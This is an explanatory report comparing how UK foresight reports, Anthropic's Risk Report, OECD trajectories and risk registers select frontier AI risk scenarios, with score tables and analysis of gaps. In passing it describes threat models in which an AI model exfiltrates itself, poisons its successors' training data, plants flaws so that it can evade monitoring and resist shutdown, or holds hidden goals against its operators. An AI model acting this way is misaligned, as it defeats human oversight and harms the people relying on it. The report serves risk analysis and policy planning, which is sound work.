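# How Scenarios Are Chosen in Government and Laboratory Reports on Frontier AI Risk

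## What is a risk scenario, and what does choosing a set of them involve?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, international bodies and the companies that build these models publish reports on the dangers. They can't work through every way things might go, so they pick a few scenarios to reason about. A scenario is a course of events, or a future state, that someone describes to examine a risk or test a plan. The scenarios in one report make up its scenario set.

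Two reports from 2026 show how much such sets can differ. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for UK policymakers, describes five scenarios for the world in 2030. They range from one in which AI progress slows to one in which AI systems outperform experts at almost all mental work and resist human control. Each scenario covers jobs, security, access to the technology and relations between countries. The office wants policy teams to test their plans against the scenarios and find where the plans would fail.

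The *Risk Report* (February 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers four categories of catastrophe: sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it, automated research that dangerously speeds up technical fields, the production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and the production of novel ones. It does not describe what the world might look like. For sabotage alone, it examines eight pathways. In one, a model copies itself out of the company's computers and runs on its own; in another, it poisons the data that will train its successors. Anthropic then makes a case for how much risk there is today.

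The British scenarios describe possible worlds, while the company's describe ways a disaster could happen. In both cases, somebody decided which scenarios to include.

### The kinds of scenario

The five British futures are exploratory scenarios. An exploratory scenario is a picture of a whole future world, which planners use to test policies under different conditions. In an AI example, freely downloadable models nearly match the best commercial ones by 2030, and small firms everywhere use them, as do criminals. The scenario is useful because it shows how several developments affect one another, though none of them is itself an accident or an attack.

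A risk scenario is a specific path from a hazard to a harm, and it names the actor, the steps and the outcome. Developers often call it a threat model. In one scenario, a model that writes much of an AI company's code hides a flaw in it, a later model uses the flaw to evade monitoring, and the staff can no longer shut the later model down. The usual name for that outcome is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The steps matter because a safeguard could interrupt the sequence at each one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pointed to a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its current capabilities to posing a catastrophic threat.

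The labels "worst-case", "central" and "benign" describe where a scenario sits relative to others in its set, and an author can apply them to a whole world or to a single path.

A reasonable worst-case scenario is the most severe version of a risk that planners still judge plausible enough to prepare for. An AI example might be criminals using a model to break into a water company's systems and cut off a city's drinking water for weeks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives one from flood planning, in which a river flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and knocks out electricity and other essential services for several weeks. Officials have worded the test slightly differently over the years. In the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, they asked for a challenging version of the event after excluding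 highly implausible ones. In an internal method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, the version must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on appropriate background information. Under each of these wordings, experts have to judge where plausibility ends, and their judgement can change.

The central case assumes that present trends continue, and people often read it as the expected one. For AI, this would mean that models keep improving at roughly the pace of the last three years and by 2030 can do most of what a remote office worker does. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, sorts the possibilities into progress that stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes all four as plausible, but "continues" is the obvious candidate for a central case. The British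 set has no single candidate, because the same trend in what models can do could affect people in different ways. Two of its five futures assume continued progress, and in one of them the labour market adapts while in the other AI displaces large numbers of workers.

In a benign case, the harms stay small or the safeguards contain them. An example for AI is a future in which models take over routine paperwork, defenders gain as much from them as attackers do, and most displaced workers find other jobs. "Benign" is relative, however. In one of the five futures described by the British Government Office for Science, progress is slow and harms are mostly contained, but hostile states still use AI agents to try to influence voters before elections. The office groups its futures by the pace of technical progress and, in its overview, calls none of them central or benign.

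### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, and anyone can check it later. A scenario describes what could happen if certain conditions held. For example, a scenario might describe what happens to a hospital programme that counted on better models if AI progress slows after 2028 and investors pull back. This exercise may still be useful if the slowdown never comes. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* described the aim as finding a resilient course of action, one that can withstand a range of future conditions.

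The Government Office for Science says that its futures are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood is out of scope. It argues that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possibilities is unknown, more data and calculation will not settle how likely each future is. The way the set was constructed gives further reasons not to estimate likelihoods.

The five futures overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, or to start in one and move into another. The probabilities of overlapping cases need not add up to one, so "20% for the slow future" has no clear meaning until somebody defines the boundaries between the futures.

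Each future is also very specific. The office scores it from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties, which are factors it judges both very influential and very uncertain, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible profiles. Any one profile is improbable, even if it represents a large family of similar ones well. Adding detail can lower a scenario's probability but never raise it, because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Yet a detailed story is often easier to believe than a bare one.

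The five futures also assume that the UK government takes no new action, so knowing how likely each one is would be of limited use to people who are about to make UK policy.

These are decent reasons, but authors who leave out the numbers still make judgements about probability. Calling a future "plausible" is already a rough statement about its probability, and an author who drops one as implausible has judged its chance to be below some threshold without stating the threshold. An official who must divide a budget among five futures will also end up weighting them, even if the weights are equal.

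Risk registers do attach probabilities to their scenarios. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* explains that a reasonable worst case does not predict what is most likely to happen, and then estimates how likely it is to occur within five years. The two are compatible because the estimate covers only that bad outcome, which makes sense for a bounded event in a fixed period. The UK government gives a 5–25% chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, on the assumption that up to half the population develops symptoms.

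Anthropic mostly grades its risk scenarios in words. It calls the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. A footnote gives the arithmetic behind such rankings, which is the standard formula for expected damage:

E[D] = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of one potential harm, dᵢ is its size, and the sum covers all potential harms. The company sometimes makes rough estimates this way and otherwise reasons informally. Its grades rely on tests of what the models can do, and those tests become outdated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's next risk report, from August, on an unreleased model. In that report, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected increases in capability.

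Other researchers have asked experts to estimate probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if things go on as they are. The paper's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is much lower than the one for deaths, so a 10% probability of catastrophic harm does not imply a 10% probability of mass death.

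### The choices behind a set

Choosing a set of scenarios involves at least six decisions. Some are made in the brief, the written mandate that specifies which question, risks, period and audience the authors should cover. The authors make the rest as they work.

Planners choose the question and the time period together. The Government Office for Science asks what the world might look like in 2030, with a few remarks on 2040. UK risk planners ask what emergency could strike within five years, or within two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Such short periods are poorly suited to slow harms, so UK planners separate acute risks, which are discrete emergencies, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over many years. They class the evolving impact of AI as chronic. The question can also narrow from one edition of a report to the next. According to ComplexDiscovery's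 *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats*, the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to "emerging risks" at the edge of what general-purpose AI can do.

The authors next choose the axes, for a set of worlds, or the risk categories, for a set of paths. A topic without its own axis can still appear in the text, but the authors do not vary it systematically. The Government Office for Science says that its six uncertainties do not focus explicitly on social effects, and it suggests that users develop points such as loneliness, inequality and job quality themselves. Anthropic's four categories exclude child safety, political bias and labour-market effects, which it leaves to other research teams.

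Severity and plausibility cut-offs then remove cases that are too mild or too unlikely. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the UK register includes only risks with a national impact. UK planners discard highly unlikely extremes, and Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it sees a specific reason why AI would change the pattern. The method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also appears to allow a risk to be left out when evidence for it is thin, and such a rule affects new technology most.

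The number of scenarios varies widely. The British foresight set has five worlds, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four classes, and the 2026 risk register has 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios). Anthropic defends a short list by saying that its staff would otherwise spread themselves thin. However, a short list leaves out other ways harm could occur. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the company's August report, Anthropic uses a separate term for harm that arises through none of its eight pathways and argues that this term is low. The post's writer finds the argument unsatisfying because it comes down to the report's authors having tried hard to think of other pathways.

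The same hazard can look more or less severe depending on whether a scenario assumes government action or other protective measures. The British futures leave out new UK government policy so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes, though in one of the five futures allied countries still agree on safety standards. Anthropic instead counts its own safeguards before it grades the risk. Comparing the two documents therefore means comparing risk before any new UK policy with risk after a company's safeguards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged risks both with and without countermeasures. They thought that pragmatic countermeasures would make AI harms less severe, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for some risks, including weapons and cyberattacks.

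The last choice is what to publish, so a published set of scenarios can be shorter than the set used internally. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of a fuller internal assessment, and according to the accompanying guide, some highly sensitive areas are neither published nor individually listed. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February report for public safety reasons.

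### Where scenario planning came from

The word "scenario" became common in planning through Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. In the 1950s and early 1960s he wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin and unfold. These look like today's risk scenarios. Nobody had data on such wars, but a written sequence gave critics something specific to dispute. Around 1970, planners at the oil company Shell, most famously Pierre Wack, brought the method into business. Before the oil shock of 1973, they gave managers contrasting stories about the oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply. These stories look more like exploratory scenarios.

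Civil contingency planners added the practice of defining one severe version of each emergency, so that they could compare very different risks and all prepare for the same event. By the 2015 register, British officials and outside experts had listed about 80 types of event. The older models are still in use. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says recent work by Shell, RAND and the UN's climate panel inspired its own AI scenarios.

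### The documents

Authors make these choices in five kinds of document, each with its own readers.

- Government foresight reports, such as the one from the Government Office for Science, are for policymakers across government, who use them to develop policies and test them against different futures.
- International assessments give many governments a common account of the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes the main one, the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 nations support it, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* relates.
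- National risk registers help people prepare for emergencies. The UK government aims its register at risk and resilience practitioners, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations.
- Developers' safety frameworks commit a company to look for certain dangers in its own models and to guard against them. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary and limits it to catastrophic risks. The readers are the company's own staff, the public and, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), external reviewers.
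- AI laws tell developers which risks they must assess and give regulators something to enforce. The EU's AI Act does this through the term "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a definition of catastrophic risk with thresholds of its own, which Anthropic deals with in separate compliance documents while it uses the phrase in its plain meaning elsewhere.

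## How did the UK government arrive at five AI futures for 2030?

Officials built the UK's first set of AI futures quickly in 2023 because they wanted the scenarios to inform the international AI Safety Summit that the government was hosting that November. The Government Office for Science dated the resulting report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), January 2024 but didn't publish it until April 2025. In June 2026 the office replaced it with the five futures now in use. Both sets end in 2030, so the first covers about seven years and the second about four.

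The delay before publication made the first set of scenarios look old. The report used evidence up to autumn 2023 and treated an open-source model close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, as hypothetical. Three months before it came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction as much to train as its Western competitors. The Government Office for Science now cites that release as one of the reasons for a new set. The report had warned that parts of it might soon be out of date and that, because it was produced quickly, it might have missed evidence or perspectives.

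### From 32 combinations to five

The officials started with desk research and workshops, and more than 70 experts contributed to the project. They listed 27 factors that would matter to AI's development but that nobody could confidently predict. They then grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

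The Government Office for Science wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of five uncertainties, including capability and safety. In the low-capability outcome, AI improves gradually and only responds to people's requests. In the high-capability outcome, it acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself. For safety, protective measures either keep pace with the technology or lag behind while organisations put AI into critical systems anyway. The office called using only two outcomes an "unrealistically binary simplification" but accepted it to keep the next step manageable.

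Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To shorten the list, the officials used impact mapping (a graphic planning method) and morphological analysis, which lists every combination of outcomes and removes those the analysts judge incoherent. They checked for coherence by comparing outcomes in pairs. For example, they might ask whether high capability could exist alongside open access, then alongside controlled access, and so on through the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 judgements to make.

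If the analysts decide that high capability and open access can't coexist, that one judgement removes every combination containing both. The other three axes can each take either value, so this excludes 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations. Now suppose the five axes are placed in a row and the "high" ends of neighbouring axes are always incompatible. Those four exclusions leave exactly 13 combinations. The office also ended up with 13, though not necessarily in this way. Its method chapter lists neither the excluded pairs nor the 13 remaining combinations, so a reader of that chapter can't check the judgements that removed most of the combinations.

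The officials removed combinations that looked particularly implausible, but their test seems to have been loose, because they kept others that workshop participants had considered less natural. Participants thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, weak safety and poor international cooperation, and that low capability fitted best with open access. Yet one of the final five scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", combined the highest capability with the most open access, and another, "AI Disappoints", combined the lowest capability with the tightest control. Including such combinations makes sense in a stress test, which would be of little use if it contained only the expected ones.

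Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios to help identify five that were diverse and interesting. But a vote on individual scenarios doesn't compare the 1,287 possible sets of five, so the five most popular may resemble one another. Measures of distance between scenarios are meant to detect this problem.

Finally, the officials wrote a story for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every axis. This brought back the middle values they had set aside, such as the 3 that "AI 'Wild West'" scored on capability. The officials had therefore never applied the pairwise test to some of the futures that the office published, at least not in their final form.

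The office deliberately left any largely benign or favourable future out of the first set. It did so because the scenarios, like those of 2026, contained no new UK policy, and most of the experts believed that good outcomes would need government action. The office did not regard a good future as implausible, and it described one separately as a vision. It also kept a list of "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030, including the leak of a leading company's models and an AI system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all mental tasks.

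### The 2026 revision

For the new set, the Government Office for Science largely kept its critical uncertainties but rearranged some of their contents. It separated labour displacement from adoption, bringing the total to six, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. It moved limits on data and computing power from the access axis to the capability axis. It also renamed "Safety" as "Security", and says it changed this and other titles for clarity.

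The definition of the axis also changed. In 2023, a high safety score required models to reflect a widely accepted set of societal values, and the assessment included potential bias. The level of misuse was part of the separate axis for use. The 2026 security axis leaves out bias and covers whether models do what their operators intend, whether people can control them and understand their reasoning, and how much harm malicious users do with them. A single score therefore combines how models behave with how people misuse them. The future called "Transformation Economy" scores 4 because its AI systems generally behave as intended, although serious malicious use persists and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) still give attackers significant help.

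Each axis is scored from 1 to 5, from less to more of what its title names, within the range that the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a future that scores 1 on capability has AI that is substantially more capable than the systems of 2026, and one that scores 1 on adoption still has widespread use. A high score can be good or bad, since 5 on security is reassuring but 5 on labour displacement means that AI is replacing large numbers of workers. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a press account for civil servants, incorrectly describes the axes as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

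Technical progress slows after 2028 in two of the five futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In "Slow Burn", organisations use AI cautiously and most jobs survive. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues until AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. "Augmented Growth" brings an economic boom in which people still supervise most work. "Transformation Economy" brings recession-level unemployment, with much of the profit going abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029, and the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and already runs critical systems.

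The headings of the scenario narratives give these scores:

| Future | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

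Some scores in the headings differ from those elsewhere in the report. In the text description of the Slow Burn chart, security is around 5 and labour displacement is just above 0, but the heading lists them as 4 and 1. In the description for Augmented Growth, cooperation is around 4, but the heading lists it as 5. These descriptions are approximate, so the differences may mean little. A mismatch in Annex C, which compares the two editions, is harder to dismiss. Access in Slow Burn is 2 in the annex but 3 in the heading. The Government Office for Science printed the same two numbers in the PDF version, so the mismatch isn't an error specific to the web version.

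Annex C also matches each old future with the closest new one. The table below shows these matches along with the scores for capability and for safety or security, which matter most.

| 2023 future | Capability, safety | Closest 2026 future | Capability, security | Main changes according to Annex C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1, 4 | Slow Burn | 1, 4 | Wider access, lower adoption |
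| AI "Wild West" | 3, 2 | Open Frontier | 1, 2 | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4, 5 | Transformation Economy | 3, 4 | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5, 4 | Take-Off | 5, 1 | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5, 1 | Take-Off (merged) | 5, 1 | Overlap with Knife's Edge |
| None | | Augmented Growth | 3, 5 | New |

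The office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off because both older futures dealt with AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. This made room for Augmented Growth, which the office added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. "Balanced" is now one of the set's stated principles. Augmented Growth is close to the kind of future that the 2023 rule excluded.

The merger left the new set without a future in which AI is both extremely capable and freely available. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was about highly capable open-source models that anyone could use. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, and a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. The office's own evidence doesn't rule out a future with both features, since the office puts open-weight models only about three months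 behind closed ones and notes that the gap has shrunk during a period of rapid progress.

In its executive summary, the office says it used the same method for both sets, but the 32 combinations, the shortlist of 13 and the vote all date from 2023. For 2026, six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations. The office reports new evidence, rewritten stories, expert workshops and peer review, but no new elimination, shortlist or vote. The 2026 set therefore looks like an edited version of the 2023 set, with some scores changed.

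### The missing combinations of capability and security

The five futures of 2026 score (1,4), (1,2), (3,5), (3,4) and (5,1) for capability and security. Two five-point scales allow 25 pairs, so any five futures leave at least 20 pairs unused, which is not a flaw in itself. A coarser grid is fairer for judging coverage. No future scores 3 on security, so each has either good security (4 or 5) or poor security (1 or 2).

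| | Poor security | Good security |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | Slow Burn |
| Progress continues | None | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Take-Off | None |

The five futures fill only four of these six boxes, though they could have filled five. The average security score is 3 when progress slows, 4.5 when it continues and 1 when it takes off. An official who reads all five could easily conclude that AI will be safest if progress continues.

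In the first missing future, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, and companies have put it into payment systems, hospitals and power grids. The systems often take actions that nobody asked for, and criminals use them to run long hacking campaigns. The country has a steady run of serious failures in technology it can no longer do without, though there is no sudden acceleration and no single AI system with a secret plan.

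In the second, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and stays under control. Most people's mental work has lost its market value, and whoever directs the AI systems has great power. This future would test tax, welfare and competition policy more cleanly than Take-Off. If a plan for mass unemployment failed in Take-Off, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the unemployment or the hostile AI in charge of critical systems.

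### Does the method justify the gaps?

The 2023 workshops give little support to the first gap. Experts there judged weak safety to be strongly coherent with both low and high capability, so it would be odd if weak safety were implausible at middling capability. The Government Office for Science evidently didn't consider that combination implausible at the time, because the "Wild West" future had scores of 3 and 2.

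Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Government Office for Science expects safety measures to lag further behind capability the faster AI improves. If so, security should generally be worse in the futures where progress continues than in those where it slows, but the published scores show the reverse. The office also judges that AI with human-level abilities, particularly in dangerous fields such as hacking, will probably arrive before anyone has a robust way to make it follow its operators' intentions. In the futures where progress continues, AI matches most people at most mental tasks, so this judgement nearly describes the missing future.

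The second gap is easier to justify. If safety tends to lag behind capability, a very fast advance with good safety is less likely than one without it. But the combination is still possible, and the office itself mentions that existing techniques might prove adequate or that AI systems might absorb human values from their training data. The 2023 set also included a future with these scores, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which was given 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In that scenario, however, one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully, so the office may be right that the 4 was inaccurate.

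Both gaps appeared during the revision, the first when the office lowered the capability score of "Wild West" from 3 to 1, and the second when it lowered the safety score of "Knife's Edge" from 4 to 1. The office says that "Wild West" now represents a slowdown, and that the lower score for "Knife's Edge" fits its themes better and takes in those of the merged scenario. Neither is a reason to think the old combination couldn't happen. Some of the change may just reflect a new scale, since a capability score of 1 describes far better AI in 2026 than it did in 2023. But the new scale can't explain the empty box in the new grid, where all the scores use the new definitions.

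The office could have used the place freed by the merger to fill one of the gaps. Instead, it used it for Augmented Growth, which is in the same box as Transformation Economy. This gave it two futures with almost the same technology and very different labour markets, which may well be the more useful contrast for the departments that deal with employment and the economy. The choice is reasonable, but it is about which subject to emphasise, and the coherence test doesn't require it.

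### The office's defence

The office never claimed to cover everything, and its futures aren't mutually exclusive. Each story concentrates on the most pressing issues in that future, but some of the points apply to other futures too. An annex describes the three levels of technical progress separately, so that policy teams can write their own stories around them. A team could create the first missing future by combining the technology from Augmented Growth with the security problems from Open Frontier.

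Users can also add shocks, and the office suggests three kinds: the failure of a policy that people expected to work, the end of a trend they expected to continue, or an event they didn't expect. In one example, the safety checks agreed by governments and leading companies don't work because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its applications. If users added that shock to Augmented Growth, security would collapse while technical progress continued. Another example is worldwide support for common safety standards, which would move Take-Off towards the second missing future. Even without an added shock, the office warns in its outlook to 2040 for Augmented Growth that dangerous systems could still spread, because enforcing safety measures worldwide remains difficult.

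All of this helps a team that has time, expertise and a reason to look for the gap. A busier team will test its plan against the five futures as printed, and so will never consider widespread insecurity in a world where progress has simply continued. The office also wants the set to serve as a shared baseline that makes long-term planning consistent across government. If the health, energy and defence ministries each invent their own version of the missing future, they lose that baseline for that case. Anyone who mixes parts of different futures also has to repeat the check for consistency that the morphological analysis was meant to provide.

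### Stated limits

The Government Office for Science is fairly open about other weaknesses. It describes its framing as "techno-political", and it generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use of AI. It concedes that very capable systems might still get limited use because access is restricted, or because laws, habits and public feeling hold organisations back, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. None of the five futures works this way, since the three with capability of 3 or more all have adoption of 4 or 5.

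The office also warns that limits on computing power, energy and data could hold AI back in many of its futures. Part of its evidence on capability comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own. Those estimates are based mostly on well-defined work such as programming, where a computer can check the answer, and may not apply to less clearly defined tasks.

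The office's rule is to leave UK policy out of the futures, although it acknowledged in 2023 that nobody can plausibly imagine the UK government doing nothing until 2030. In 2026, it added that public trust might be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads governments to intervene, but it treated such interventions as out of scope. The rule also seems inconsistent with Augmented Growth, a future in which the EU and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) establish shared safety standards. It is hard to see how the UK could help establish those standards without adopting a policy, and the good security in this future depends partly on them.

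The report also puts estimates of likelihood out of scope, but it makes judgements about likelihood elsewhere. One of its key findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI until 2030. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so on this point the office seems to regard that future as less likely than some of the others. Annex C has two more such judgements: AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and Slow Burn shows the lowest plausible level of adoption. A careful reader can piece together a rough ranking from these remarks, but it is harder to challenge than a stated order or numerical estimates would be.

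### Three futures for the health service

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the five futures for its own planning, and the Government Office for Science describes how. The department wanted to test its strategies against these existing futures and find actions that would work in several of them.

It first assumed high AI capability, reasoning that advanced AI will exist whatever the health service does, so the useful question is how the UK deploys, governs and gains from it. It then interpreted four of the other uncertainties for health and care. Access meant the infrastructure needed to run AI at scale and the resulting dependence on suppliers. Security meant whether rules can manage the risks without making the country less competitive. Adoption meant how deeply AI is built into the system and whether this leaves the UK with skills of its own or tied to one company's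 platform. Global cooperation meant whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much say it has over international standards.

The department had fixed AI capability at a high level, so it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two slow futures. It extended these three further in time to make them more extreme, then examined how each would affect the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, partly to find out whether the futures were credible and complete, and revised them based on the answers.

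The selection follows from the department's question, but it removes Open Frontier as well as slow technical progress. Open Frontier was the only future apart from Take-Off with poor security, and in it AI-enabled cyberattacks frequently disrupt critical infrastructure. The three remaining futures score 5, 4 and 1 on security. In two of them AI mostly works as intended, and in the third it secretly works against its operators. None of them covers a hospital that loses its booking and laboratory systems to criminals every few months, which may be the scenario hospital managers most need to rehearse.

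Slow Burn and Open Frontier are also the two futures in which public opposition or cultural expectations deter some uses of AI in healthcare. In the three futures the department kept, adoption is at 4 or 5. The department may have varied the level when it developed its own versions, since depth of adoption was one of its questions, but it would have had to add any reluctance among patients and doctors itself.

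## How do the OECD and the International AI Safety Report choose their futures?

The OECD's four trajectories to 2030 differ mainly in how quickly AI becomes more capable, whereas the five British futures differ on six critical uncertainties. The trajectories appear in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by OECD staff, so they don't carry the official views of the organisation or its member countries. The International AI Safety Report used a shortened version of them the month the paper came out, which gave them a much wider audience.

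The OECD team reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, identified the factors driving AI progress and extended measured trends to 2030. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios, and the team refined them. The work uses evidence up to October 2025.

### What AI can do in each trajectory

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025. They handle short, clearly defined tasks, need detailed prompting and still make things up. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can finish tasks that take a person hours or days. It reasons about mathematics and science at a researcher's level but still struggles to learn new skills after release.

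If progress continues, AI can complete many month-long professional projects that are entirely digital. People set the direction and the limits, and the AI learns on the job to some extent. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all mental work and can revise its own strategic goals. Robots still mostly lag behind people in physical jobs unless they were built for the role.

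The team scored each trajectory on the OECD's capability indicators, nine scales on which 5 means roughly human level. It calls the scores for 2030 hypothetical. The last row of the table gives the length of software tasks that AI completes at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

| | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
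| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring its own reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task length | | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |

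The four main trajectories assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory lags, so a system can write a good report and then fail at a job that depends on what it learned last week. In "Superintelligence", AI exceeds the human level on most of the scales. The scenarios therefore vary both the pace of progress and the mix of abilities, but they don't systematically vary anything outside the technology.

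### How the team turned pace into numbers

The task lengths come from a simple model. METR, the research organisation whose estimates the British officials also used, found that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The OECD team started from a task length of 137 minutes and changed only the time between doublings. In the stalled case, the length doubles once and then stays the same. In the others, each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before if progress slows, the same time if it continues, and 0.9 times as long if it accelerates.

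If the first doubling takes T months, then *n* doublings take

t = T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

and the task length grows from L to L × 2ⁿ. With T = 7 and r = 1, eight doublings take 56 months, which is roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030. The result is 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24 days.

These days are 24 hours long, so 24 days of effort is more than three months of full-time work. The "month-long" projects in the OECD's description are therefore longer than they sound.

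The accelerated case is extremely sensitive to *r*. Over the same 56 months, r = 0.9 gives about 15 doublings and a task length of roughly ten years. At 70 months, the formula gives an infinite length. The team avoids this by not extrapolating beyond a task length of one month, where it thinks the measure stops being useful. It also calls the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and shows that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster.

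The stalled case has a different problem because its ceiling is close to what models can already do. The ceiling for software tasks is about four and a half hours (the table rounds down), yet an annex reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could already manage tasks of 217 minutes. A single modest improvement would nearly reach the ceiling. The team presents the numbers as illustrations of four broad classes, and they are best read that way.

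### Plausible, but with no probabilities

The OECD team assigns no probabilities to its four trajectories because it thinks the uncertainty is too great. It keeps all four because it judges that the evidence isn't strong enough to discount any of them. This test is generous, especially in a field where experts admit to low confidence and can rule out very little.

The team lists reasons for and against each trajectory. Progress could stall if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if training in step-by-step reasoning helped only with subjects such as mathematics and coding. A stall is less likely because researchers have found improvements steadily for years, and even disappointing methods would probably bring some gains.

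Whether progress accelerates depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers using tools from early 2025 were about 20% slower but believed they were faster. These trials used old tools, and even a large gain in programming speed might not help much if researchers lacked the computing power to run their experiments.

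The interviews suggest a rough ranking of the scenarios. Asked what performance they expected in 2030, the experts described levels that matched slowing or continued progress. Some also found acceleration or superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. The team describes these disagreements by subject but doesn't say how many of the nine experts held each view, so readers can't tell whether one expert or eight thought a scenario possible.

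### What happens when only the technology varies

The OECD would give the same scores to two futures for which a police force or a hospital would need very different plans. In both, progress continues, and by 2030 AI can carry out a three-month software project. In the first, a few companies sell access, watch for abuse and close criminals' accounts. In the second, anyone can download the model, and extortion gangs run hundreds of copies.

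The same applies to the concentration of power, the adoption of AI and how states behave. The OECD team discusses all of these, but mainly as causes of faster or slower progress. For example, cautious public opinion might slow development, and rivalry between countries might restrict access to chips or prompt large national investments. The team also notes that slow technical progress could coincide with broad public acceptance, and fast progress with declining acceptance, but it doesn't turn these combinations into separate scenarios.

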